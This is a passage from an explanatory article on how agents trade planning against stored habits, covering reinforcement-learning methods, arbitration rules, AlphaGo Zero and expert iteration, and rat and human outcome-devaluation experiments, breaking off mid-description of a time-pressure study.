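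Training a network with squared error can teach it a bad action when a situation has several good ones. Suppose a van blocks the cycle lane and the cyclist can steer a metre to the left or a metre to the right. If the planner picks each side half the time, the error is lowest when the network steers straight ahead, into the van. A network that outputs a probability for each action avoids this, since it can learn to give each side a probability of 0.5.

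Squared error also penalises mistakes of the same size equally, even when their consequences differ. If the cyclist passes the van 20 centimetres too close, she may be knocked off her bike, while passing it 20 centimetres too wide does her almost no harm.

### Improving the objective directly

*Policy gradient* methods do not need recorded answers. The agent tries actions, sees the rewards and changes its weights so that the better actions become more probable. Millidge and colleagues derive the rule by differentiating the inference objective. For a single choice, it is

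> change in weights ∝ average of [gradient of log q(a | x)] × [r(x, a) − α log q(a | x)]

where the gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more probable.

Consider again the choice between option A, which gives a reward of 1, and option B, which gives 1.8 or 0 with equal chance. The temperature is 1, and the policy has a single weight, φ, which is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. At φ = 0, the agent chooses each option half the time. The rule then gives these changes:

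| What happens | How often | Change in φ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 50% | +0.85 |
| Agent chooses B and gets 1.8 | 25% | −1.25 |
| Agent chooses B and gets 0 | 25% | −0.35 |

Even the losing trial makes B slightly more probable, because −log q is positive. Only the average matters, and it is +0.025. If the agent keeps taking small steps in the average direction, φ settles at 0.1, where the probability of A is 0.525. Planning with the true chances held fixed gives the same probability. The agent reaches it without knowing the coin's odds, because the coin produces wins and losses at the true rate.

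However, a single trial gives a poor estimate of the average change. The changes in the table are between 14 and 50 times as large as their average, and it takes about 1,200 trials to reduce the typical error of the average to 0.025. According to Millidge's post, this high variance is the usual drawback of estimating a gradient without ever computing a solution.

If the learner can calculate how J changes with the action, it can follow that slope and needs less sampling. Amos notes that such methods can get stuck in a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a better answer exists elsewhere. But they cope well with several equally good answers. A learner using this method to pass the van, for example, will settle on one side.

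### Bootstrapping values

An agent can also store the value Q(x, a) of each action and compare these values when it has to choose. A planner computes them by passing messages backwards from the end. Millidge and colleagues show that *Q-learning* can amortise this computation. After each step, the agent moves its stored Q(x, a) towards

> r(x, a) + V(x′)

where V(x′) comes from its own stored values for the next situation. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*, since one estimate serves as the target for another. Here V is the soft maximum from the previous section, and as the temperature approaches zero the rule becomes ordinary Q-learning.

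Suppose roadworks add 5 minutes to the last street of the cyclist's ride, which has eight junctions. She always takes the same route and uses Q-learning, fully updating her stored value at each junction as she goes. Her first ride corrects the value at the eighth junction. Her second corrects the seventh, because the target there now includes the corrected value at the eighth. The correction moves back one junction per ride, so it reaches the first junction on her eighth ride. A planner who hears about the roadworks makes the same eight corrections in one backward pass.

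Some of the targets are wrong until the pass is complete. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* presents this as a general difficulty of reinforcement learning, where the learner has no set of correct solutions to learn from and has to use a substitute. Millidge considers the consequences underappreciated and often unfortunate.

Comparing stored values is easy at a junction with three exits, but a robot that can apply any amount of force to each joint has infinitely many actions to compare. Engineers therefore often train a second network, called a policy network, to output the action with the highest value. *Soft actor-critic*, which combines policy gradients with Q-learning, uses both a value network and a policy network. The value network stores the results of looking ahead, and the policy network stores the results of comparing actions.

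### Plans and policies, iterative and amortised

Policy gradients, Q-learning and soft actor-critic occupy one cell of the two-way classification by Millidge and colleagues from the first section.

| | Plan: a whole sequence of actions | Policy: a rule for single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | cross-entropy method, path-integral control, sequential Monte Carlo | iterative LQR |
| Amortised | empty in 2020; compare fixed action patterns in animals | policy gradients, Q-learning, soft actor-critic |

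The *cross-entropy method* draws many sequences of actions, simulates each one with the world model, and keeps those whose total reward exceeds a threshold. It then draws new sequences that resemble the ones it kept, and repeats. *Path-integral control* keeps every sequence but weights it by the exponential of its total reward. The ride with two turns has four possible sequences, which take 20, 30, 30 and 50 minutes. If they start equally probable and the temperature is 1, one round of weighting gives the 20-minute route a probability of 0.56. A second round raises this to 0.79, and a third to 0.91. With a threshold of 25 minutes, the cross-entropy method would converge on that route after one round. *Sequential Monte Carlo* extends a set of candidate sequences one step at a time and reweights them at each step, so it can keep several very different plans under consideration.

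Iterative LQR produces a rule for choosing actions instead of a sequence of actions. LQR, the linear quadratic regulator, is a standard method in control engineering that solves a problem exactly when the effects of actions are linear and costs are quadratic. The iterative version approximates a harder problem with one of this form around the current situation, solves it and repeats. The resulting rule may be useless in other situations, but the agent needs it only for the current one. A reader of Millidge's post asked how to classify an agent that writes a program to solve its problem. If the agent writes the program for the case at hand, it is computing a new rule, as iterative LQR does, but the rule is amortised if the agent keeps the program and runs it on later cases.

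Millidge and colleagues suggest filling the empty cell by training a network with policy gradients to output whole sequences. In the textbook example of a fixed action pattern, a greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to the nest with its bill, and finishes the movement even if someone removes the egg halfway through.

The algorithms in the table all address the same inference problem. An agent can solve that problem once, store the solution and act on it without further planning, so planning as inference is compatible with habit. If the cyclist moves to a new flat, a network trained on the old ride will still assign probability 0.59 to going left until further training changes it. This looks like a habit by the psychologists' criterion, since the action persists after the cyclist stops wanting its outcome, but the stored policy is also a correct solution to the inference problem that the network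 was trained on.

A comment under *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* pairs direct optimisation with planning as inference, and amortised optimisation with "deontic action", in which a social cue prompts an action without planning. The pairing works only if "planning as inference" means iterative inference.

### The amortisation gap

Suppose two situations arise equally often, and the best setting of some control is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The loss is the squared distance from the best setting. An agent that must store one setting for both does best with 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 in each situation. An agent that optimises separately in each situation chooses 0 and 1 and has no loss, so the amortisation gap is 0.25.

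The average loss can be low even when the loss in one situation is high. If the situation that calls for 0 makes up 90% of cases, the best shared setting is 0.1. The loss is then 0.01 in the common situation and 0.81 in the rare one, for an average of 0.09.

The gap closes if the function can distinguish the situations. Label them x = 0 and x = 1, and let the stored rule be θ₀ + θ₁x. With θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 1, the rule gives the best setting in both. Alternatively, the agent can keep 0.5 as a first guess and improve it in each situation. If each step halves the distance to the best setting, the loss falls to 0.0625 after one step and to about 0.016 after two. Amos finds that learned functions work without such steps when solutions vary predictably with the situation, the range of situations is not too wide, and each solution consists of at most several thousand numbers.

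Amos also describes work by Cremer and colleagues (2018), who distinguished the amortisation gap in variational autoencoders from an *approximation gap*. The approximation gap arises when the true posterior lies outside the family of distributions the method can choose from, so optimising each case separately does not remove it.

The cyclist loses a minute and a half by following a stored rule that ignores closures. This loss is an amortisation gap, because checking for closures and planning each ride would remove it. If she instead plans each evening but commits to a whole route before she can see the warning sign, she loses the same amount to an approximation gap. Planning for longer would not help, because she cannot change a fixed route when she sees the sign.

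### Unfamiliar situations

A function with no amortisation gap can still fail in situations that never came up in training. The rule θ₀ + θ₁x gives the best setting at x = 0 and x = 1, but if the best setting at x = 3 is 0, the rule gives 3 and has a loss of 9. This failure could not have been predicted from the two training situations, and a more flexible function that fits them equally well might do worse.

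Adding the new situation to the training data does not fully solve the problem either, because no straight line passes through all three points. The best line has an average loss of 0.21. Since the situation is no longer unfamiliar, the remaining error is an amortisation gap, which a more flexible function can now close.

According to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, what an amortised agent can do in new situations depends entirely on how well its function generalises. Millidge doubts that current neural networks generalise accurately far from their training data. An agent that optimises on the spot avoids this problem as long as its world model and its measure of success still hold in the new situation. Either may fail to hold if the agent learned it from the same limited experience.

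### With unlimited computing power

A network that copies a fixed record can at best become a perfect model of its data, even with unlimited computing power, as Millidge claims. Suppose 80% of the riders in the record take the 20-minute bridge and 20% take the 30-minute underpass. A perfect copy takes the bridge with probability 0.8, and more computation will not raise that figure. If no rider in the record ever took the bridge, nothing in the data would lead the network to suggest it. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* makes the same point about a language model that learned from the internet of 2022. Asked for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI with human values, the best possible model of that data would produce what people in 2022 would have guessed such a book contains.

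The post's chess example is less convincing because it gives the planner a complete world model and the learner only a sample of what that model can produce. Millidge observes that a search program needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, while an amortised player would have to see millions of games. But an agent that has the rules can generate those games by playing against itself, and learn from them by policy gradients or Q-learning. With a large enough table, it could also run the search program in every possible position, store the moves, and then play exactly as the program does.

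The reader who objected that computing power can also generate data added that this holds only if the agent's exploration doesn't keep it out of any situation that matters. In the chain of states from the previous section, an agent that always leaves at the first step never discovers what is at the far end, however many attempts it makes.

Computing power also cannot generate data where no simulator exists. The cyclist gets one ride home per evening, however fast she thinks. But a planner would have to learn its map from the same rides, and unlimited computation would only find the best route on a map that may be wrong. Direct optimisation therefore has an advantage when the planner has a sound world model and the learner cannot use it to produce more data.

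When computing power is limited, planning and learning differ even if both use the same world model. A planner works only on the situation it is in, while a learner has to prepare for every situation that might arise. Chess has more than 10^40 positions, far too many to list in a table, so a learned player has to use a much smaller function. That function will be wrong in some positions unless it has learned a way of searching.

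## When is planning worth its cost, and how is it combined with stored policies?

An agent that has both a planner and a stored policy needs a way to choose between them, which researchers call *arbitration*, or to combine their results. Some arbitration rules make the agent more accurate, while others save it time. An agent can also skip arbitration by letting the stored policy guide the planner.

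### Trusting the more certain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain values each action twice, once by searching a world model and once by looking up a stored value. Each method produces a spread of possible values, with a mean and a variance. The rule is

> Q(x, a) = the planner's mean if the planner's variance is smaller, and the stored mean otherwise

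The agent then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(x, a)), where β is an inverse temperature.

Suppose the cyclist's planner estimates that the underpass route takes 30 minutes, give or take 4, while her stored estimate is 33, give or take 2. She uses the stored estimate because it is more certain. She may still use the planner's estimate for the bridge, because she makes the comparison separately for each action. Daw and colleagues mention a softer version that averages the two estimates, weighted by their certainty, which would give 32.4 minutes here.

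The variance measures only epistemic uncertainty, so an agent that is sure a coin is fair has no such uncertainty about the value of betting on it.

Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain because it can apply each new experience to every relevant calculation. Stored values are learned by bootstrapping, so new information reaches them one step at a time. But searching introduces errors, which Daw and colleagues represent as noise that accumulates with every step, and looking up a stored value adds no such noise. Neither method's estimates ever become fully certain, because both methods gradually discount old experience to allow for changes in the world.

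In the simulations, an artificial animal had to press a lever and then enter a food magazine. The planner controlled both actions at first. After long training, the stored value took over the lever press, which was two steps from the food, while the planner kept control of the magazine entry. When two actions earned two different foods, the planner also kept control of the first step, because the same amount of experience was spread over more possibilities. The model was meant to explain these patterns, which had been found in rat experiments.

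The rule gives the agent a better estimate but saves no time, because the planner has to finish its search before the agent can compare variances.

### Paying for time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, made this objection and proposed a rule that puts a price on delay. The agent plans the value of an action only if

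> VPI(x, a) > R × T

where T is the time that planning takes and R is the average reward the agent has recently been earning per unit of time. VPI is the *value of perfect information*, meaning how much the agent expects to gain by learning the action's true value.

Learning an action's true value is useful only if it could change the agent's choice. If the action currently looks best, the agent gains when its true value is below that of the second-best action. If the action does not look best, the agent gains when its true value is above that of the current favourite. The gain is the difference between the two values, and it is zero in all other cases. The value of perfect information (VPI) is the average gain over the values that the agent's stored estimate allows.

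Suppose the cyclist's stored estimate for the bridge is 20 minutes with probability 0.9 and 45 minutes with probability 0.1, and she knows that the underpass takes 30. Checking the bridge changes her route only on evenings when it is closed, and then it saves her 15 minutes, so the VPI is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 minutes. If each minute of thinking takes a minute from her evening, she should check whenever checking takes less than 1.5 minutes. She also lost an average of 1.5 minutes per evening by following a stored rule that ignored closures.

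Such a rule could lead to an infinite regress, since the agent might have to think about whether to think. Keramati and colleagues avoid this by computing VPI entirely from the stored estimates, using a quick formula. For example, if the stored estimate for the favourite route has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, VPI is 0.8 minutes when the next-best route is equally fast, 0.17 when it is 2 minutes slower, and practically zero when it is 10 minutes slower. With practice, the agent therefore comes to act from habit when one option is clearly better, but keeps planning when the options are nearly tied.

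According to Daw and colleagues, the choice of controller for an action depends only on how certain the two controllers' estimates are, so two actions with different outcomes should stay under the planner's control even if one outcome is much better. Keramati and colleagues instead predict that habit will take over if the outcomes' values differ enough. When they wrote, they knew of no experiment that had tested this.

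In a simulation of an animal with a lever and a food magazine, the animal stopped planning after about 100 trials. It changed its behaviour at once if the food was made aversive after 40 trials, but kept pressing the lever if this happened after 240. Because the test gave no food, the average reward R slowly fell towards zero. Time spent thinking then meant giving up little reward, so the animal eventually began to plan again.

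The rule is approximately optimal if planning gives the true value of every action, which Keramati and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. In an entirely new task, the stored estimates are very uncertain, so the agent plans, but this wastes time because it doesn't yet know anything about the task. The agent can also fail to plan when it has good reason to. When the cyclist hears on the radio that the bridge is closed, her map changes but her stored estimates do not, so VPI is the same as on any other evening.

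### Planning a few steps ahead

Both rules treat planning as all or nothing. The first section described a cyclist who looks two junctions ahead and relies on stored estimates beyond that. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people do the same, and call it *plan-until-habit*. An agent that plans k steps values an action as

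> Q(x, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ Q_habit(x′, a′)

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards the world model predicts, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts delayed rewards, and Q_habit is the stored value of the best action a′ in the situation x′ that the agent expects to reach after k steps. When results are uncertain, the agent averages over them. The agent acts from stored values alone when k is zero, and only plans when k is large enough.

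The planning depth, k, determines which changes the agent can take into account. Suppose the cyclist hears of roadworks on the street after her eighth junction, but her stored values don't yet reflect them. With k = 2, she can't plan for the delay until she reaches the seventh junction, and with k = 3, until she reaches the sixth. If the only good detour leaves from the fourth junction, she needs a depth of at least 5 to take it.

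A deeper search takes more time, so an agent under time pressure should choose a smaller search depth k. In a three-stage choice task, Keramati and colleagues found signs of shallower planning in people who had 700 milliseconds per choice than in those who had two seconds. Daw and colleagues had also considered partial search. They suggested comparing uncertainties at every stage to decide whether to search further or use a stored value, which would let k vary between branches of the same search.

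In all these schemes, the habit is a stored value. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, examine an arrangement in which the habit is instead a stored sequence of actions. The planner treats this sequence as one option alongside single actions. The cyclist would compare "ride home the usual way" with turning towards the underpass and, after choosing the usual way, would make each turn without further evaluation. This arrangement needs no separate arbiter, because the planner chooses when to use the habit.

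### A stored policy as a prior

Planning as inference offers another way to combine the two, with the stored policy as the prior, p(a | x). The agent looks for action probabilities q that maximise

> the average of Q(x, a) under q − α × KL divergence from q to p

The first term rewards good actions, while the second charges the agent for departing from its habit. The solution is

> q(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) × exp(Q(x, a) / α)

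Suppose two actions have values of 2 and 1, and habit gives the worse action a probability of 0.9. At a temperature of 1, the better action has a weight of 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74 and the worse one has 0.9 × exp(1) = 2.45, so the agent takes the better action with probability 0.74 / (0.74 + 2.45), or about 0.23. At a temperature of 0.25, the weights are 0.1 × exp(8) = 298 and 0.9 × exp(4) = 49, so it takes the better action with probability about 0.86.

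| Temperature | Probability of the better action, equal prior | Probability of the better action, habit favours the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.455 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 |

Multiplying every value by four has the same effect as dividing the temperature by four, so the agent overrides its habit when the differences in value are large enough. However, no value, however high, can make the agent take an action that has a probability of exactly zero under its habit.

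The formula shows how to weigh a habit against the values, but the agent still has to compute those values. Using habit as a prior saves computation only if it also limits which actions the agent evaluates. Suppose the agent draws five candidate actions from its prior and simulates only those. If habit gives the better action a probability of 0.1, all five draws miss it 59% of the time. If the probability is 0.9, all five miss it once in 100,000 times. A small search is therefore reliable only if habit already makes good actions likely.

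### Habits in active inference

Active inference papers use the same formula for whole plans:

> q(plan) ∝ E(plan) × exp(−γG(plan))

G is the plan's expected free energy, γ is now an inverse temperature instead of a discount, and E is the habit term, a prior probability for each plan. The formula omits a term for how well each plan fits the observations so far. The agent can learn E by counting how often it has followed each plan, so repetition strengthens a habit whether or not the plan was rewarded.

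Suppose an agent has two plans and starts with a count of one for each. It follows the first plan eight times while that plan is better, which raises the plan's habit term to 9/10. Then the world changes, so that the first plan has a value of 1 and the second a value of 2. At an inverse temperature of 1, the agent follows the second plan with a probability of 0.23, as in the example above. This is more than the second plan's 1/10 share of the counts, so the habit slowly weakens. If the counts grow at their expected rates, the agent needs about 15 more choices before it follows the second plan half the time.

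The balance between the terms also depends on motivation. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* (2026) simulates tasks such as the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the colour the word spells. When the simulated agent had little motivation to do well, a strong habit that conflicted with the task produced fast, inaccurate responses. When the agent was highly motivated, the same habit made it only slightly slower and less accurate.

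A fixed prior is probably too simple to describe how people behave. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), models in which habits strengthened with repetition fitted the data better than models with constant habit strength. At least half of the participants also adjusted the habit's influence according to whether it helped or hindered them.

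*Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* (Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo, 2019) models habits as stored results. A cache lets the agent reuse an earlier answer instead of evaluating its plans again, whereas the habit term biases a fresh evaluation. After the change in the example above, an agent that evaluates its plans again immediately lowers the probability of the old plan from 0.9 to 0.77, while one that relies on a cached probability keeps using 0.9.

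Maisto and colleagues simulated three caching schemes, which save different amounts of computation and have different limits. They conclude that caching the probabilities of plans can explain perseveration, where an animal or person keeps repeating an action that no longer fits. They also suggest that there may be several kinds or stages of habit, only some of which depend on an estimate of the current context. For example, a cyclist with a context-dependent habit might take one set of turns on evenings when the warning sign is lit and another on all other evenings. She still has to work out which kind of evening it is, but then needs no further planning.

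### A stored policy as a first guess

Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Control as Hybrid Inference*, use the stored policy as the starting point of a search. Their agent chooses each action in four steps:

1. The stored policy, trained by soft actor-critic, gives a mean and a variance for the next action. The agent applies it repeatedly inside a learned world model to get a rough plan seven steps long.
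2. The agent draws 500 sequences of actions around this plan and predicts the reward of each.
3. It shifts the plan towards the sequences that earned more, and repeats the sampling and shifting several times.
4. It takes the first action of the refined plan and starts again from wherever it ends up.

The variance of the policy's first guess determines how much the search can change it. Suppose the guess for an action is 0, the best action is 1, and the agent weights candidates by exp(−2(a − 1)²). If the guess has a standard deviation of 2, one round of weighting moves the mean to 0.94. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the mean moves only to 0.04. An untrained policy is uncertain, so the search largely determines the action. As the policy becomes more confident, the search changes its guess less, and the agent shifts from planning to habit without a separate mechanism to choose between them.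 However, the search also does little to correct a policy that is confident but wrong.

Using habit as a first guess gives a different result from using it as a prior when the agent keeps computing. Suppose again that the two actions have values 2 and 1, with a temperature of 1, and that habit gives the better action a probability of 0.1. If habit is a prior, the final probability of choosing the better action is 0.23, however long the agent computes. If habit is a first guess, and each round of weighting starts from the result of the last, the probability is 0.23 after the first round, rises to 0.45, 0.69 and 0.86 over the next three, and eventually approaches 1.

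Tschantz and colleagues first tested the method on a point that had to move from one corner of a square to the opposite corner through a small gap in a wall. Early in learning, the stored policy's predictions were vague and had little influence on the final plan, but by the end the search hardly changed them. The researchers expected the balance to shift back towards planning when the environment changed, but they mention only preliminary experiments on this.

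A second test used Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six controls. The hybrid agent learned faster and reached a higher score than soft actor-critic or a planner that used the cross-entropy method. However, the planner scored below previously published results, which weakens the comparison with it. Tschantz and colleagues attribute the low score to using fewer parameters, and argue that a good first guess lets a planner that uses little computation do well. The result is a proof of principle, since it comes from only one benchmark of this kind.

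Training the stored policy also posed a problem. A planner considers hundreds of action sequences and carries out only the first step of a good one, so the record of the agent's actions contains few bad ones, and a policy trained on that record never learns to avoid them. Training on the simulated sequences as well, including the ones the planner rejected, was crucial.

The hybrid agent runs its search at every step, even when the search changes almost nothing. Tschantz and colleagues suggest stopping the search once the policy's standard deviation falls below a threshold, which would save computation. This would again be arbitration by uncertainty, but the agent would check only the stored policy's uncertainty and could do so before planning.

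### Search that trains its own policy

In *expert iteration*, the agent also stores the result of each search. A search guided by the current network chooses better moves than the network would alone. The agent trains the network to imitate those moves, then searches again with the improved network. In the example with two actions, if a search raises the probability of the better action from 0.1 to 0.23, the agent stores 0.23 and starts the next search from there. Anthony, Tian and Barber named the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Their program learned the board game Hex from scratch and defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

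DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), used the same idea. Its network takes in a Go position and outputs a probability P for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. The search runs many simulated lines of play. At each position in a line, it follows the move with the highest total of

> average result so far + c × P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

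where c is a constant. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that estimate to the averages of all the moves that led there.

Suppose c is 1, the network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B a probability of 0.1, and after 100 visits the search has tried A 90 times and B 10 times. The second term is then 0.9 × 10/91 = 0.099 for A and 0.1 × 10/11 = 0.091 for B. B needs an average result only 0.008 higher than A's to get the next visit. The network's preference works like a first guess, directing the early search but having less influence as results accumulate.

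AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations per move while training against itself. Its neural network then learned to predict how often the search had visited each move and who won the game. The search improved the network's move probabilities, and the better network made the next search more effective.

Silver and colleagues also measured how well the final network played without search. The results below are on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

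| Program | Elo rating in 2017 |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as the complete program that had beaten a European champion two years earlier. With search, the same network was 2,130 Elo points stronger. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. After millions of training games, the network had stored much of what search could find, but far from all of it. These ratings are for one network from 2017, and a larger or better-trained network could store more.

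### Exchanging training for thinking

AlphaGo Zero's designers could have trained it for longer and had it search less, or the reverse. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using programs of the same type that played Hex on small boards. With 10 times as much computation in training, a program could play at the same strength using about 15 times less computation during play, until there was no search left to remove.

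As with any stored policy, how much to train depends on how often the program will use the result, and Jones's figure implies a best division for Hex. If T is the computation spent on training, the computation needed per move falls in proportion to T to the power −1.18, because 10 to the power 1.18 is about 15. For n moves, the total to minimise is

> T + n × K × T^(−1.18)

where K depends on the strength required. Setting the derivative to zero shows that T should be 1.18 times the total spent on play. The cheapest program of any given strength therefore puts about 54% of its computation into training, however many moves it will make. A program that has to make 100 times as many moves should train about 8 times as much and search about 12 times less per move. The calculation breaks down when it recommends less search than the program can do.

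Measuring computation alone leaves out what planning contributes to learning. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues studied this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2021), using MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns its own world model. They varied whether the agent planned to produce training targets, to choose actions during training, or to choose actions afterwards. Planning helped most during learning, by improving the targets and leading the agent to more useful experience. Shallow searches worked as well as more elaborate ones except in the hardest reasoning tasks, and planning alone did not make agents generalise well to new situations. Much of an agent's skill may therefore come from planning during training, even if it never plans afterwards.

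More recent work suggests that how well computation at the time of use can replace training depends on the problem. In a paper presented in 2025, Snell, Lee and colleagues compared language models given the same total amount of computation. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, the small model could beat one 14 times larger if it was allowed more attempts and revisions. On the hardest problems, extra computation at the time of use helped very little, and more training was more effective. This is partly because a search needs some good candidates to choose from, as with the agent whose five draws from a bad habit usually miss the better action.

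In principle, an agent should keep computing as long as further computation is expected to improve its choice enough to justify the time and effort. Keramati and colleagues' 2011 rule applies this principle to a single decision about whether to plan. Applying the principle exactly would require knowing what the computation will find, and working that out can be harder than the original problem. Practical rules all instead use something the agent can estimate, such as the variance of a stored value. Which of these substitutes the brain uses is still unsettled, and *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (2024) describes the shift from goal-directed to habitual behaviour as "not yet fully understood".

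In some domains, researchers have measured how much computation during training can replace computation during use, but no formula predicts this for a new domain. The best division between the two also depends on how many times the agent will use what it learns before the world changes.

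## What do experiments show about habit and planning in animals and people?

The cyclist's ordinary ride home looks the same whether she is planning or following stored turns. A rat pressing a lever for food may likewise be planning or acting from habit, and the difference shows only when something changes. Experimenters therefore let an animal or a person practise an action, then change what the action leads to or how much its result is worth, and measure how much the behaviour adjusts.

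### Making the food unwanted

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the standard test, *outcome devaluation*, in 1981. It has four steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenter makes the pellets unwanted while the rat has no chance to press for them. One way is to let the rat eat until it is full. Another is to give it free pellets and then inject lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
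3. The rat returns to the lever, but pressing no longer produces food. The experimenter counts the presses.
4. Pressing produces food again, which shows whether the rat really has stopped wanting it.

In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats received 40 free deliveries of food on each of three days, with an injection immediately afterwards. The test without food lasted 10 minutes, and the final check lasted 15 minutes.

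The third step has to take place without food because the rat could otherwise learn at the lever that pressing now brings something unpleasant. Without food, a rat can press less from the start only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe two requirements: the animal must know what its action produces, and it must judge that outcome by its current needs. A stored response such as "in this box, press" contains neither piece of information, so a rat that relies on it keeps pressing.

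Adams and Dickinson found that moderately trained rats pressed a lever less for food they no longer wanted. In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second.

Experimenters still find that rats can keep pressing a lever for food they have learned to avoid. *Stimulus control of habits* describes 20 rats, half of which learned to avoid sucrose pellets. In a test without food, these rats pressed as much as the others and still chose the lever that matched the signal they saw. They pressed less than the others once pressing produced pellets again, which shows that they had already disliked the pellets during the earlier test.

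Continued pressing is therefore good evidence that something other than a judgement about the food controls the press. It is weaker evidence that a habit has become strong because, as de Wit and colleagues point out, an animal or person with poor goal-directed control would also fail the test.

### More training does not always produce a habit

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 and 1988 that rats could stay sensitive to devaluation after long training. Later experiments also indicate that the number of presses is only one of several influences on this sensitivity.

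How quickly a habit forms also depends on how pressing is linked to reward. On a *ratio schedule*, each press has a fixed chance of producing food. If that chance is one in three, a rat that presses 30 times a minute gets about ten pellets a minute, and one that presses 60 times gets about 20. On an *interval schedule*, a press produces food only after some time has passed since the last reward. If that time averages 30 seconds, both rats get about two pellets a minute. According to *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022), interval schedules tend to produce habits faster than ratio schedules with the same amount of training.

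*On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressing for alcohol on a ratio schedule can stay flexible through long training. Devaluing the alcohol by letting the 44 rats drink some beforehand reduced their pressing both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. With further training, some rats became less sensitive to devaluation, but others became more sensitive.

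A conspicuous signal can promote habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when the lever slid into the box. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but became insensitive within six sessions. A stored response needs a situation to trigger it, and the lever's arrival is easier to recognise than a box in which the lever is always present.

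Some of an animal's actions can become habits while others do not. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* reports that after long training, mice kept pressing for devalued food, but they licked less and checked for food less. This resembles the 2005 simulations by Daw, Niv and Dayan, in which the planner kept control of the action closest to the food.

### Attempts to produce habits in people

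In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that longer training produced habits in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. This devaluation reduced key-pressing for that snack less in the three-day group than in the one-day group. As of 2018, no other published experiment had shown this effect of longer training in people.

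De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect five times between 2011 and 2016, and failed each time.

| What people practised | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected an electrode |
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenter removed an earpiece |
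| Pressing a key to earn coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| Pressing a key to earn snacks (two experiments) | 1 or 3 days | People ate one snack until they were full |

In the shock experiment, people responded 74% less to the signal that had become harmless and 2% less to the other signal. In the noise experiment, they responded 79% less to the signal that had become harmless and 1% more to the other. Training length made no significant difference in either experiment. Its effect was close to significant in the noise experiment, but it was not consistently in the expected direction, since the group with the most training was if anything more flexible than the group with half as much.

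Pool and colleagues then repeated Tricomi's experiment in four laboratories with more than 300 people, using an analysis they had fixed in advance. None of their samples showed a significant effect of training length. When they combined their results with earlier ones from the same task, devaluation changed behaviour by 0.54 standardised units after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

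An exploratory analysis of the same data suggests one reason for the conflicting results. People who reported little emotional stress started out goal-directed and became more habitual with training, whereas people who reported a lot were already habitual after moderate training. Tricomi's participants performed the task in a brain scanner, and Pool and colleagues cite evidence that people who volunteer for scanning are less anxious than other volunteers. More of Tricomi's participants may therefore have started out goal-directed, so that training could make them more habitual. The researchers found this pattern after the main test had failed, so it still needs to be tested in a new experiment.

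Other apparent habits in people may have been goal-directed. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test from earlier work by de Wit and colleagues. The test had classified participants' behaviour as habitual, but the re-examination found that they knew enough about the outcomes to have based their choices on them.

### Habits under time pressure

A person may also have a habit but suppress it before it affects what they do. *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues, 2019) tested this by controlling how long people had to prepare a response. The 22 participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols, and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols.

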